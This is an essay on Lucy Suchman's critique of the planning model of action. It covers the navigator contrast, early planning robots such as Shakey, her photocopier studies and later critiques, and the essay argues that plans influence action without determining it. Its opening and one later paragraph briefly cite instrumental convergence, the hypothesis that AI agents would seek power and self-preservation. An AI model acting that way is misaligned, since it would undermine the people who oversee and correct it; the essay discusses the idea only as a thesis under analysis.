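# Situated action versus plans as a critique of goal-directed agent models

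## The planning model of action

Situated action is the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's term for action whose course depends essentially on its circumstances. She introduced it in the 1980s, while working at a Xerox research laboratory in California, as an alternative to the planning model of purposeful behaviour, which most artificial intelligence researchers then accepted. In the planning model, an agent acts purposefully by forming a plan and carrying it out. A plan is a representation, made before or during action, of steps meant to reach a goal. Suchman thought that people act more loosely than this, and that a plan is one of the things they consult as they act.

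The old dispute matters again because of instrumental convergence, a well-known thesis about AI risk. It predicts that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as power and self-preservation. This is easiest to imagine for an agent that works out what its goal requires and then does it, which is close to the model of action that Suchman attacked.

### Two navigators

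Suchman's *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985), a doctoral thesis later published as a book, opens by contrasting two navigators. The European navigator charts a course before he leaves, using principles that apply on any sea, and relates every later move to it. His effort goes into staying on course, and if something unexpected happens, he must change the plan before he can respond. The Trukese navigator, from the islands of Truk (now Chuuk) in Micronesia, sets off with an objective but no plan. He steers by the wind, waves, current, stars, clouds and the sound of the water on the side of the boat. He can point to his destination at any moment but cannot describe his course.

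Suchman took the passage from her thesis adviser, the anthropologist Gerald Berreman, who in 1966 was summarising a 1964 article by fellow anthropologist Thomas Gladwin. Gladwin had made the stronger claim that the voyage went forward without any planning, unless one counts the intention to reach a particular island. For Suchman, the European navigator represents the accepted scientific model of purposeful action. She thought that model was appealing partly because it supplies a ready explanation, since anyone can read the plan off the chart, while the Trukese sailor struggles to say how he steers. She argued that all situated action, planned or unplanned, is fundamentally like the Trukese sailor's.

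The contrast does not hold up well as ethnography. *Navigation in the Western Carolines* (Goodenough, 2011) describes the system that sailors use across the long chain of atolls on either side of Truk, drawing on Gladwin's later fieldwork and that of others. A navigator there memorises a compass of thirty-two points, most named after the rising and setting of stars. He then learns which islands, reefs and shoals lie along each bearing from every island he knows. He practises with exercises such as "Island Looking", in which he takes each island in turn and goes round the compass naming the nearest places. *The Organisation of Navigational Knowledge on Puluwat* (Riesenberg, 1972) records a number of these memory devices on a single atoll.

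Goodenough works through a voyage from Puluwat to Tol, in Truk, which lies 160 miles almost due east. The navigator picks a reference island, Pisaras, well to the north of his route. As the canoe moves east, the bearing of Pisaras swings from north-east to north-west, passing through a series of star points that he knows in advance. These divide the trip into eight segments of about twenty miles, which he counts by estimating his speed. He also knows roughly in which segment he should begin to see land-based birds, and if they don't appear, he concludes that he is off course. When sailing against the wind, he may plan his tacks beforehand so that he crosses the direct line where each new segment begins.

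That is a plan by any ordinary standard. Of the 1964 account, only the constant adjustment still holds. The navigator corrects for current by looking back at the island he has left and seeing how far it has moved out of line with the boat. He steers by the swells when cloud hides the stars, and he may change from one star course to another partway. Goodenough stresses that this takes years of sailing to learn and that not everyone is good at it.

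Gladwin's later work differs from the article that Berreman summarised. DeVita (1972), reviewing Gladwin's book *East is a Big Bird*, reports that plans and decisions on Puluwat depend on a body of information the navigator must already have. Stahl, in *Cognitive Processes in Navigation* (1977), quotes a passage from the same book on the need to hold the canoe steady on course while continually estimating its position. Stahl found much the same habits in Mark Twain's memoir of Mississippi steamboat pilots, though he kept Gladwin's contrast with modern European navigation.

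The cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins, himself a navigator in the Western tradition, complains instead in *Sailing the open ocean without instruments* that European and American researchers kept reading the assumptions of their own navigation into the Micronesian system. Micronesian navigators imagine the canoe as standing still while the islands slide past it. Western observers found this puzzling, but Hutchins argues that it makes the reckoning simpler. According to UCSD's course guide *Cognition in the Wild Ch. 2*, his later treatment holds that the two traditions compute similar things but represent them very differently. Finney, in *Nautical Cartography and Traditional Navigation in Oceania*, likewise compares the island method to Western dead reckoning, done with other concepts. Neither Hutchins nor Finney is answering Suchman, and Hutchins admits that he cannot be sure of his account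 because he never sailed with these navigators. Still, if navigators in both traditions are solving the same problem of course and distance, it is hard to say that only those in one tradition have a plan.

Suchman's argument rests on other evidence, so none of this refutes it. A navigator who memorises his route and then adjusts it to conditions at sea arguably illustrates her view better than the example she chose.

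### Planning as a search from the goal

The planning model, as Suchman describes it, treats action as a kind of problem solving. The actor must find a path from an initial state to a goal, which is a state of affairs that the actor acts to bring about. Each available action has preconditions, which must hold before the actor can take it, and effects, which hold afterwards. Suchman credits Allen Newell and Herbert Simon with the classic statement of this view, in 1972, though she thought the underlying idea was about as old as Western philosophy. In the model, the surroundings matter only as conditions that help or hinder progress towards the goal. The actor may complete or revise the plan along the way, but at every point the plan comes first and the action follows from it.

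In a small example, a robot must fetch a box from another room, and one door joins the two rooms. At the start, the robot is in room A, the box is in room B, the door is open and the robot's gripper is empty. The goal is for the box to be in room A. The robot has five actions.

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Go to B | robot in A, door open | robot in B |
| Pick up the box | robot in B, box in B, gripper empty | robot holding the box |
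| Carry the box to A | robot in B, robot holding the box, door open | robot and box in A |
| Put down the box | robot holding the box | gripper empty |
| Open the door | door closed, gripper empty | door open |

The planner works backwards. It keeps a list of facts that it wants to be true, and finds an action that would produce one of them. It then strikes out whatever that action produces and adds whatever the action needs. If G is the list and *a* the action, the list one step earlier is

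G′ = (G − effects of *a*) ∪ preconditions of *a*

provided that *a* does not undo anything else on the list. For the box this goes as follows.

1. The planner wants the box in A, and only carrying it there has that effect. The list becomes: robot in B, robot holding the box, door open.
2. Only picking up the box leaves the robot holding it. The list becomes: robot in B, box in B, gripper empty, door open.
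3. Only going to B puts the robot in B. The list becomes: robot in A, box in B, gripper empty, door open.

All four of those facts are true at the start, so the search stops. It found the steps in reverse order, so the plan is to go to B, pick up the box and carry it to A.

Now suppose that somebody closes the door just after the robot has picked up the box. The robot can no longer take its one remaining step, so the planner has to search again, starting with the robot in B, holding the box, and the door closed. Carrying the box requires an open door, so the obvious repair is to open the door just before carrying. But the conditions needed before opening the door would then include the gripper being both empty and holding the box, which is impossible. The search abandons that branch and puts picking up the box just before carrying it. Before that comes opening the door, and before that putting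 down the box, whose precondition the robot already meets. The one remaining step has become four: put down the box (which undoes the robot's last action), open the door, pick up the box, and carry it to A.

A robot could also manage the door without a plan if it had a suitable policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each situation an agent may meet. The policy might be: if the box is in A, stop; if the door is closed and the gripper is full, put the box down; if the door is closed and the gripper is empty, open the door; if the door is open, go to B, pick up the box, or carry it to A, whichever the robot is in a position to do. A robot with this policy makes the same four moves as the replanning robot without planning a sequence. However, someone had to supply the rules for closed doors or the robot had to learn them, and the policy has no rule for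 a locked door.

### Shakey and the trouble with surprises

The example leaves out how the robot detects that the door has closed. Engineers at the Stanford Research Institute ran into this problem with Shakey, a robot they began building in the mid-1960s to navigate a series of rooms and move objects between them. By Suchman's account, a program called STRIPS (1971) made the plans by working backward from the goal. It picked actions that would achieve the goal, then treated their preconditions as new goals. A second program, PLANEX, monitored the plan's execution.

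Suchman's complaint is about what PLANEX watched. It followed the progress of the plan and took for granted that, when the system had run a step, the robot had made the corresponding move. It did allow for sloppiness. Each movement added a random error to the robot's estimate of its own position, and when the accumulated error grew large enough the program switched on a camera and took a fresh reading. (The Carolinian navigator, counting his segments and watching for birds, works in much this way too.)

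Earl Sacerdoti, a planning researcher at the same institute, describes closer monitoring by PLANEX in a 1977 account that Suchman quotes. He writes that PLANEX continuously checked the plan's "kernel", the set of conditions on which the rest of the plan still depends, against its model of the world. For the box robot about to carry its load home, the kernel is the first list in the search above: robot in B, robot holding the box, door open. The method has the same weakness under either description, because it compares the plan with the robot's model. When a passer-by shuts the door, the door in the model stays open and the check succeeds. The error estimate does not grow either, since it covers only the robot's own movements. Sacerdoti thought the method nearly adequate for Shakey, which had few actions and a known uncertainty for each, but inadequate for any richer setting.

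His own system, NOAH, instructed a human apprentice instead of a robot. It gave him one instruction at a time and asked whether he had carried it out. It treated "yes" as meaning that he had understood the instruction and done it correctly, and "no" as a request for more detail. The apprentice could also ask why a step was necessary or report that he could not do it. NOAH could therefore detect a problem only if the apprentice noticed it first. If he misread an instruction and answered "yes", the program would continue as if he had done the step correctly.

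All these systems divided the work between a part that made the plan and a part that carried it out. The MIT computer scientists Agre and Chapman (1988) later described these parts, in *What are plans for?*, as a smart planner and a dumb executive. The executive performs the steps and monitors only the conditions the planner specified. In their example, a person walks to the kitchen to fetch a pen. If the planner foresaw that the kitchen door might close, it could write a branch into the plan; if not, the executive gives up and hands control back. Surprises that don't get in the way are harder to handle. If a pen is lying on a desk just outside the kitchen, an executive that looks only for trouble will walk past it.

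Agre and Chapman trace the word "execution" in AI mainly to *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), by the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. They suspected that speaking of "executing" plans made it natural for researchers to think of a plan as a nearly complete list of actions and of following one as running a program. Outside computing, people mostly use the word in law and administration, where the person executing something has little room to interpret or improvise. They offer this explanation as a guess, but it fits the systems that Suchman describes.

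### Suchman at Xerox PARC

Suchman came to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) in 1979 as a doctoral student in anthropology, with an interest in American institutions. In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the expanded 2007 edition of her book, she recalls how a photocopier became her subject. Customer service managers had travelled from Rochester, New York, to report that buyers found a large new model too complicated, although its advertisements promised that users only had to press the green button. She persuaded her colleagues to install one at PARC and videotaped co-workers trying to use it. They were scientists and engineers, so a general lack of technical skill could not explain their troubles. She concluded that making sense of any unfamiliar machine takes work, and that better instructions would never remove that work.

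Suchman's colleagues built a computerised adviser to coach people through using the copier. They based it on the planning model, writing goals and plans into the program to control what it did. Suchman therefore had a working machine with the theory built into it, which few critics of a theory of action get, and her thesis examines what happened when people tried to follow the machine's guidance.

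She examined those encounters as someone trained in ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that studies the everyday methods people use to make sense of what they and others are doing. In an experiment by its founder, Harold Garfinkel, students asked a supposed counsellor yes-or-no questions about a personal problem and received random answers. As Suchman retells it, the students took the answers as advice. One asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study, got a "no", and explained that the counsellor had told him not to come. The students treated each answer as evidence of what the counsellor had in mind, then used that supposed intention to interpret later answers. To someone with this training, the plan that an observer finds behind a person's action may likewise be the observer's way of making sense of it, and need not be what produced it.

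## What it means to call a plan a resource

The plans people attribute to themselves raise the same doubt. A driver who says she took the ring road to avoid the school traffic may be reporting what guided her, or she may be giving a sensible account of something she did without much thought. Suchman complains in her thesis that planning researchers switched between these possibilities, using "plan" sometimes for a framework in which an observer describes action and sometimes for the psychological mechanism that produces it.

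Miller, Galanter and Pribram clearly meant a plan to be the mechanism that controls action. They defined it as any hierarchical process in an organism that can control the order of a series of operations, and thought it essentially the same as a computer program. Suchman finds several difficulties with this view. If a plan can go down to any level of detail, an involuntary response could have one too, so having a plan would not distinguish deliberate action from involuntary responses. People also form intentions they never act on, and do things intentionally without having planned them, as when a driver brakes because a small child has run in front of the car. A planning theorist could reply that the driver has a standing plan not to hit anyone, but it is then hard to think of an action that would count as unplanned.

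### Vague beforehand, tidy afterwards

Suchman's own argument, in the preface to the 1987 book, starts from the claim that people never fully anticipate the circumstances of their actions, which keep changing. A plan must therefore be vague, to leave room for what the planner cannot foresee. She borrows an example from the planning researcher James Allen. Turning on a light usually means flipping a switch, but in a basement it may mean tightening the bulb, and in an old house it may mean hitting the wall. Someone who knows only that a person intends to turn on the light cannot tell which of these the person will do.

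Her other premise is that when people describe an action afterwards, they present it as carrying out a plan and leave out the improvising. Some evidence for this comes from experiments by Schmidt and colleagues (1978), which Suchman describes in the thesis. They asked people to work out the plan behind somebody else's actions. The participants settled on a single hypothesis, rearranged the events into "in order to" and "because" relations, and tried to explain away any action that did not fit before they would reconsider. Schmidt and colleagues concluded that understanding an action just means recognising the plan. Suchman objects that "recognising" a plan assumes that it was there beforehand. Because the participants were interpreting other people's actions, the experiments only suggest that people fit their own past actions to a plan in the same way.

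From these premises she concludes that plans neither determine the course of action nor adequately reconstruct it. The first claim needs a small repair, because a plan made in advance need not be vague. The box robot's plan in the earlier example was completely precise, and it failed when somebody closed the door. Unforeseen circumstances mean that a plan must be either vague or liable to fail. Either way, the actor has to supply something the plan does not contain, so the plan alone cannot determine what happens, though it could still be one cause among several.

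Suchman thought plans were useful because they were vague. People can say what they intend without describing how they will do it, and leave the details until they can see them. AI researchers regarded this vagueness as a fault to be corrected by adding detail.

### Five propositions

In the fourth chapter of the thesis she sets out her view as five propositions. In plain words, they are:

1. Plans derive from action. People act by improvising, and their plans and later accounts are attempts to describe that activity.
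2. People deliberate when something that they were doing without thought becomes a problem.
3. A situation does not arrive with its facts already settled. People establish between them what the facts are.
4. They do this largely with language, and what an expression conveys depends on the circumstances in which someone uses it.
5. People therefore have to reach an understanding on each occasion, from the particulars in front of them, because no fixed stock of shared meanings will do it for them.

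The idea that plans derive from action comes from the philosopher and social psychologist George Herbert Mead. He distinguished the part of us that acts, by improvising, from a reflective part that has to make the action an object in order to describe it. Suchman admits that this is one of the more controversial pieces of his theory, and in some ways incoherent. Svein (2023), in *Planmessighet og hverdagsliv*, a course note on this chapter for students in Oslo, gives a more everyday example. The designers of some large sites, such as university campuses, laid out no footpaths until people had worn short cuts into the ground, and then built paths along them. Once built, the paths presumably affect where people walk, so a plan can derive from action and still guide what people do next.

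Suchman draws on Martin Heidegger for her account of deliberation, by way of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who sat on her thesis committee. A blind man who is handed a cane and asked about it can report that it is light, smooth and about three feet long. When he walks with it, he notices the kerb instead of the cane. If the cane broke, he would notice it again and start working out what to do. Heidegger thought that people at such moments reason in "if-then" form (if they want this result, they will need those means), which is close to the backward search of the planning model. In Suchman's account, planning therefore has a practical purpose, which is to get the activity going again. She adds that planning rests on skills it does not describe, such as, in this example, knowing how to walk with a cane.

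An example that Suchman takes from the linguist John Gumperz makes the propositions about language easier to follow. In a small office, one secretary asks another whether she will be there for ten minutes, and the other tells her to go ahead and take her break, though nobody had mentioned one. One could write a rule for interpreting such questions when secretaries ask them around break time, but Gumperz thought such rules would be neither general enough to cover other situations nor specific enough to predict the reply.

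Garfinkel once asked his students to write out such background in full. They wrote what the speakers in a conversation had said on the left of a page and what the speakers had understood on the right. He kept demanding more precision until they gave up, complaining that the task was impossible. Suchman's explanation is that each clarification raised new things to clarify, so the students were creating the list as they went, not copying out one that already existed. She thinks the same is true of instructions and plans, in that whoever follows one has to work out on the spot what it means. The exercise supports only a limited conclusion, because Garfinkel was asking for a description that left nothing to the reader, and a plan can fall well short of that and still be complete enough for the job.

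### Maps and terrain

Suchman says that a plan is more like a map than a model of action. By "model" she means something that has the same parts as the original, in the same relations, as a model of the DNA molecule does. If plans were models in this sense, their goals, preconditions and steps would correspond to the parts of the action. A map is a simplification. It can leave out most of the terrain because the traveller uses it by matching it to the terrain in front of her, which she cannot learn to do from the map alone. In the 1987 book, as Svein quotes it, Suchman adds that a plan does not control what people do any more than a map controls, in any strong sense, where a traveller goes.

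This is why Suchman thinks that citing plans and goals restates the question of what guides action without answering it. Suppose somebody asks why a driver turned left at a roundabout, and is told that the driver was planning to go to the station. He now knows the purpose of the turn, but not how the driver recognised this as the right roundabout, or why they took a queue ahead as a reason to change lanes. For Suchman, people direct their actions by the significance they find in a particular context, and the outstanding problem is to explain how they do it.

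She overstates the point a little. The plan explains why the driver turned left when somebody else at the same roundabout, bound for the hospital, went straight on. A plan is more like a route marked on a map than the map itself, since it picks out one of the available courses. Even a bare map affects where people go, and people who follow an out-of-date one can end up in the wrong place. The analogy works well against the idea that a plan supplies everything the traveller needs, but it tends to confirm that plans affect what people do.

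### Three claims that run together

Calling plans a resource could mean any of these things:

- Plans are always incomplete.
- Plans influence action but do not determine it.
- Plans are only ways of talking about action, and cause nothing.

Critics and followers often treat them as one claim, which is easy to do because Suchman wrote passages that support each.

Suchman's first claim was that plans are incomplete. In a paper on office procedures, Suchman (1983) calls the difficulty of fitting a procedure to actual work an "irremediable fact". In the thesis she uses a similar phrase for descriptions of action in general, and says that an instruction counts as complete only because it carries an unspoken "etcetera". A planning researcher can accept all this, because the planning model already lets the actor fill in details along the way, as Sacerdoti's NOAH did for its apprentice.

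The word "resource" fits best with the view that plans influence action. In her introduction to the thesis, Suchman proposes to study how people use their circumstances, "including, but crucially not reducible to, formulations like plans". In the preface to the 1987 book, she calls plans "a weak resource for what is primarily ad hoc activity". Near the end of that book, in another passage that Svein quotes, she recommends seeing purposeful action as an interaction between a representation and the details of the environment, which suggests that the representation affects the action.

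Other passages are much stronger. In the thesis, Suchman writes that plans belong to practical action "as an artifact of our reasoning about action, not as the generative mechanism". A few pages later she says that rationality anticipates and reconstructs action but does not direct it. In the 1987 preface, she says that people invoke the guidance of a plan only when somebody presses them to account for the rationality of what they did. She opens the fifth chapter of the thesis by recalling her argument that descriptions of intent are not designed to pick out "relations of strict causality". That last remark still allows intentions to cause actions in a looser sense, as smoking causes lung cancer although many smokers never get it.

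Plans cannot influence action without causing anything. The most charitable way to reconcile the passages is to read "generative mechanism" narrowly, as what moves a person's hands and feet. A plan would not be a mechanism in that sense, but reasoning with it could still change what the person decides to do. This reading fits most of what Suchman wrote, though not the remark about people invoking plans only under pressure.

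Her own examples of driving and going to work are a fair test because she chose them as cases that the planning model handles badly. To find out whether a plan has an effect, we can imagine the same circumstances with a different plan and ask whether the person would have acted differently.

She classes driving as an embodied skill. It is instrumental, because it gets the driver from one place to another, but drivers don't deliberate about it. They state rules for it mainly when they are teaching someone or when something has gone wrong. A plan to drive to the station by the ring road is incomplete, because it doesn't mention any movement of the steering wheel. It still affects the route, because a driver who had planned to go through the town centre would have left the roundabout by another exit. The idea that plans cause nothing is believable only for the steering and braking. A driver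 who swerves round a pothole and later says she did it to save her tyres is giving the swerve a purpose that she probably never put into words at the time.

Suchman thinks going to work is more deliberate, but depends so much on the day that people generally don't consider the alternatives until they are on their way. Suppose a commuter means to catch the 7.40 train and hasn't planned for a cancellation. If the train doesn't run, she sees a bus and takes it, so her plan did not determine how she travelled. It did get her to the platform by 7.40, and it may have led her to set an alarm the night before. On most mornings, however, she may just leave the house as usual and put together a plan only if a colleague later asks about her journey, in which case the plan could well have caused nothing that morning.

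So in both activities, plans are incomplete and can influence what people do without determining it. The claim that plans cause nothing is true of some skilled movements and habits, but it is false whenever a person has decided something in advance and would otherwise have acted differently.

### Finding out what one wanted

Suchman makes a separate claim in the thesis that people often do not know ahead of time what their goal is, or know it only vaguely. They come upon something they find desirable, and only then identify it as the goal they had been working towards "all along". She cites Garfinkel for this, and Svein quotes a very similar passage from the 1987 book.

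The idea that a goal appears only at the end of an action is more radical than anything Suchman says about plans, because her arguments about plans leave the goal in place. A traveller with a poor map still knows where she is going, and the Trukese navigator, as Suchman describes him, has a clear objective from the start. If the goal appears only at the end, nothing the person did earlier was a means to it, except in hindsight. A planner that searches backward from the goal could not begin.

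The claim can also mean two different things. Someone looking for a flat says she wants a garden, views a dozen places, takes one on the fourth floor with large windows, and then says she was looking for light all along. She may have wanted light from the beginning without being able to say so, in which case that goal was guiding her. Or she may have acquired the preference when she saw the flat. Suchman's general distrust of accounts given afterwards suggests that she means the second. The difference would sometimes show in behaviour, since a person who had wanted light from the beginning would probably have lingered in the brighter rooms at the earlier viewings.

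Her evidence is thin. She says that this happens "often" and "frequently" but gives no example. In the case just before this claim in the thesis, a person going to work has a fixed destination before leaving home, and the people at the photocopier already had a document to copy. Svein's note has a better candidate, the Norwegian habit of wandering into the woods with no wish to get from A to B. The walker finds her way as she goes and would probably not call the outing meaningless, but she may still have had the goal of being in the woods. The claim seems most plausible where people have to discover what is available, as in choosing a home, a career or a research topic, and least plausible for errands.

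Goals matter more than plans in instrumental convergence, because that thesis assumes an agent already has a final goal and describes the means that goal makes useful.

### Behaviourism, reaction and planning

Denying that plans in the head produce action can sound like behaviourism. Behaviourists hoped to explain human action through observable, mechanical relations between an organism and its environment. In Suchman's account, cognitive science put a mental operation back between stimulus and response. She accepts neither approach. She argues that physical movements don't determine what a person is doing, because the same movements can be part of quite different actions. She also holds that an action's meaning depends on a social and material world that other people can see, and not only on the actor's mind. The secretary's question, for example, was a request because of the office, the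 hour and the colleague who heard it.

In Suchman's account, people interpret what is going on and help to make the situations to which they respond. The abstract of her thesis describes situated action as "necessarily ad hoc responses" to other people and to circumstances, which can be misread as meaning that people merely react, as a thermostat does. She rejects the picture of people as organisms that react to a ready-made world, and she finds that picture in traditional sociology too. Garfinkel called such a person a "cultural dope", who only complies with the alternatives that his culture provides. Suchman gives the example of a lecturer who goes back over a point when she sees students wrinkling their brows, or moves on to a subtler point than she had planned when she sees them nodding. She uses this to argue that speaker and listener produce a conversation together.

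Suchman did not deny that people plan, although Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, attribute to the situated-action school the view that planning is irrelevant to everyday activity. Duguid (2012), in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action*, complains that prominent AI theorists repeatedly cast situated action as an alternative to planning, which let them defend planning simply by pointing out that people do it. Suchman's 1987 preface supports his complaint. In it she considers whether some cultures favour planning and others improvisation, or whether the choice depends on the activity or the person's expertise, and she finds some truth in both views. Her own position is that all purposeful actions are situated, "however planned", so planned actions are not a separate class that competes with situated ones.

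Duguid is less convincing when he suggests that the title of Suchman's book should have prevented the mistake. In the same preface, she describes her subject as "two alternative views of human intelligence and directed action". She means theories of action rather than ways of acting, but a hurried reader could easily miss that.

### What she later changed

Suchman (2003) replied to commentators in *Reading and writing*, part of a journal symposium on the book. She drew on that exchange and an earlier one from 1993 for the opening chapter of the 2007 edition.

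In that edition Suchman left the original chapters almost unchanged. She explains that the book belonged to a particular moment in the history of AI, and that she also believed its argument held "equally well today". Her concessions were mostly about wording, with new footnotes on phrases that had proved problematic in ways she had not foreseen. She is also modest about the photocopier research, which she calls a kind of uncontrolled laboratory inquiry. She says it was a close study of how people follow instructions, more than of how they operate machines during ordinary work.

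She restates the basic problem when she writes that "prescriptive representations presuppose contingent forms of action that they cannot fully specify". On this view, a plan is incomplete and also depends on the skills it leaves out, so it is useless to someone who lacks them. This does not imply that plans have no effects.

Duguid noticed that the theory around the argument had changed in the 2007 edition. Heidegger is gone from the index, and the most significant newcomer is Bruno Latour, who tends to blur the line between human and non-human actors. Suchman acknowledges a worry that her earlier work privileged the human, but she still distinguishes firmly between people and machines and insists that it matters when something crosses from one side to the other. Applying her findings about how people use plans to a machine would therefore require a further argument.

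Suchman restates the idea of plans as resources most clearly in *Plans, Scripts, and Other Ordering Devices*, a chapter she added in 2007. She objects to treating plans as representations that exist before action and determine it, because this hides that planning is itself an activity people carry out at a particular time and in a particular culture. She proposes to study plans as artifacts, alongside scripts and other devices for creating order, and to ask how people produce, use and fight over them, "with varying effects". If plans have effects, they are more than ways of talking. Yet she also reprinted the 1987 preface, in which people turn to a plan only when someone asks them to justify themselves.

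## What studies of people show about planning

The photocopier study fills nearly half of Suchman's thesis. Before starting it, she spent about twenty hours in ordinary offices, watching newcomers use the same model of copier with only written instructions. Both she and the newcomers were confused, and she concluded that she needed a recording she could replay. For the main study, she videotaped people using the copier with a computerised adviser that her colleagues had built. None had used the system before. Its designers meant it to explain itself to newcomers, and she expected newcomers' troubles to reveal work that practised users do without anyone noticing.

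She gave these people copying jobs that she had seen cause trouble in real offices, then left them alone. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people sharing a simple job have to tell each other what they think is going on, and the researcher can listen. She did not run a controlled experiment or draw up a coding scheme in advance, because she thought it was too early to decide which features of the situation mattered.

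A typical job was to make five two-sided copies of a bound document. The copier could make two-sided copies only from loose pages placed in an automatic feeder. The users therefore had to copy the document page by page on the glass to make one loose set, then put that set through the feeder to get their five copies.

### How the adviser read its users

The adviser first asked the user about the originals and the copies they wanted. It used the answers to select a plan for the job, which it then treated as the user's own. The designers reasoned that anyone who followed the instructions was following the plan behind them. Each screen of instructions ended with an action that the copier's sensors could detect, such as closing a cover. When the sensors detected that action, the adviser continued as if the user had understood and followed every instruction on the screen.

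To choose the next screen, the program started from the last step of the job and checked whether its conditions held. If a condition did not hold, the program went back to the step that would satisfy it and checked that step's conditions, continuing until it reached a step the user could do now. This is much like the backward search of the planning model, except that the designers had already written the list of steps.

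The method had the advantage of skipping whatever the user had already done. One pair found that their original was larger than standard paper, so they started the job again with the reduction setting. The document was still on the glass with the cover closed, and the program went straight to the Start button, as one of them had predicted. She was remembering the previous run, but the program had no record of it and had only checked the machine's state.

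The lack of a record caused the same pair trouble later. They had made their loose set and wanted to make the two-sided copies. They didn't change the job description because they thought they were still copying a bound document, so the program displayed instructions to open the copier for a bound original. One of them lifted that part and put it down again, hoping the machine would "think we're done". This failed, though Suchman notes that it would have worked if they had also opened and closed the cover inside. Eventually they realised that they should describe the document as unbound.

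### Four copies of page one

Suchman set out her transcripts in four columns. The first records what the users said and did that the copier could not detect, and the second records the few actions its sensors could register. The third gives the copier's response, and the fourth gives the designers' reason for it. The middle two columns contain everything that passed between the users and the copier, so a reader can see where the users' understanding diverged from the designers'.

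The table below summarizes an episode in which two people wanted four copies of a three-page document. The pages were already loose, and the screen had just displayed an instruction to put all the originals in the feeder.

| Users' words and actions, not detected | Detected by the sensors | Copier's response | Designers' reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide to load only page one | Document in feeder | Start button appears | Originals loaded, ready to print |
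| Look around the machine for a Start button, then find it on the screen | Start selected | Four copies, then an instruction to remove the original | Printing finished |
| Ask "So it made four of the first?" and look at the screen | Original removed | Instruction to remove the copies | Feeder empty, copies still in tray |
| Ask whether it is time to put page two in | Document in feeder | Instruction to remove the original | Feeder must be empty to end the job |

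On earlier copiers people put pages on the glass one at a time, and these two users evidently expected to do the same here. The word "all" in the instruction ruled this out, but nothing on the tape suggests that they read it. The sensors registered a document in the feeder, so the program continued, and the users took the new screen as confirmation that they had done the right thing. They expected Start to make four copies of page one, while the program was set to make four copies of whatever the feeder held. What the copier then did was consistent with both, so the users saw no sign of a problem and the program detected none.

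A human helper would have caught the mistake when the woman asked about "the first", since nobody talks that way about a one-page document. She looked at the screen for an answer and saw only that the copies were ready. When she put page two in the feeder, the program could not finish the old job and she could not start what she thought was the next one. She even thought the instruction to remove the original described what she had just done when she moved page one out of the way. Suchman calls this kind of breakdown a garden path. By the time users notice a problem, its source is several steps back and they may not be able to find it.

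People also thought they had made mistakes when they had not. One pair making five copies of a bound document saw a single copy come out and stopped to look for their error. A single copy was correct at this stage, because they were still producing the loose set. The screen showed the next step of the procedure, which did not help them because they thought the procedure had already failed. Later they guessed that the other four copies would come out automatically, and waited for them.

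Some of the confusion came from habits that work well in conversation. Users assumed that a new instruction meant their last action was right and that silence meant they had left something out. When the screen told them to slide a small cover over the document, several users closed the entire assembly that contained the cover. This returned the copier to an earlier state, so it repeated the instruction to open the assembly, which they at first took for the next step. Between people, a repeated request usually means that something went wrong the first time. Suchman found no equivalent of this loop in human conversation, which is presumably why newcomers were slow to recognise it.

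### What the videotapes can support

Suchman makes a good case that a machine with so little information about people will misread them. She also cites a 1982 thesis by Julie Burke, who compared ways of instructing someone to assemble a toy water pump. Burke found that it mattered less whether instructors spoke or wrote than whether they could interact with the learner. Face to face, they began with a minimal description and watched whether it was enough. Over the telephone, they listened for the learner's replies. Without feedback, they tended to explain too much, apparently to prevent problems they could not correct later. This suggests that the copier's breakdowns came from its lack of feedback, although neither researcher tested what would happen if the copier could detect more.

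The tapes are much weaker evidence that people do not act from plans. The woman with page two in her hand had a definite idea of the procedure, and she acted on it before any instruction appeared. Suchman writes that this idea gave the woman a "logical next action", and suggests in a footnote that people often ignore instructions because they think they already know what to do. A planning theorist could cite the episode as a clear example of someone carrying out a mistaken plan. The woman could also have been acting from a habit formed on older machines, which a videotape cannot rule out. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to give people different plans for the same job and see whether they behaved differently, which Suchman's study did not aim to do.

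Rooksby (2013), in *Wild in the laboratory*, points out that researchers in human-computer interaction sometimes cite Suchman's book as if it reported fieldwork, when its examples come from a laboratory. He defends laboratory studies that examine how people actually use a technology, and notes that the book criticizes ethnography. In her thesis, for example, Suchman objects that readers of a traditional field study have only the ethnographer's description to go on, whereas colleagues can replay a tape and disagree with her.

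The laboratory setting limits how far her findings generalise. She chose beginners and gave them jobs she knew to be troublesome. People in that position have no reliable plan of their own, so we should expect them to improvise a lot whether or not people normally act from plans.

### Checklists and production cards

*Of maps and scripts* (Schmidt, 1999) objects to Suchman's 1983 study of office procedures on similar grounds. In the case Suchman described, two clerks had to decide whether to pay an overdue bill when the original purchase order was missing. Eight items had arrived, the invoices on file showed payment for two, and the supplier was asking to be paid for only two more. The clerks worked out that the other four were on the first page of an invoice, which was missing from the file. They paid the bill and then filled in the gaps in the records so that the file looked like the result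 of the standard procedure.

Suchman took the case to suggest that an office's procedures are a product of its orderly work rather than its source. Schmidt accepts her analysis of the episode but not the general conclusion, because the clerks were recovering from a breakdown, in conditions the procedure was not designed for. The case is therefore weak evidence of how clerks use the procedure on a normal day. He adds that even then they relied heavily on their knowledge of the procedure to work out which records should exist.

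Schmidt argues that some plans are more like scripts than maps. For example, a pilot's checklist requires the crew to do or verify every item once, in the right order, and its designers wrote it to reduce the crew's discretion. His main example is a factory that he calls Repro Equipment, where workers used kanban cards to coordinate production. A card travelled with each container of parts. When workers further down the line had used up the parts, they sent the card back to the operator who made them, as an order for another batch of a stated size.

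Operators normally made the batch without looking for reasons not to. The factory made many products with shared parts and machines, and the cards spared everyone from working out what to make next. But the system coped badly with sudden changes in demand. It might order a batch of a rare part that nobody would need for months, just as a rush order came in. A forklift driver who heard about the rush order might keep the card for that part in his back pocket for a while. Once he put it back, the system carried on as before. The managers were delighted when they found out about such tricks, and the chief executive said that without them the company would have gone bust long ago.

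In the ordinary sense of the word, the cards at this factory caused much of what the workers did, since on an ordinary day a different card would have led to a different batch. Schmidt nevertheless says that the relationship between card and action is "normative" and not causal, because the workers were accountable for following the cards but could depart from them for good reason. He seems to use "causal" only for relationships that leave no discretion.

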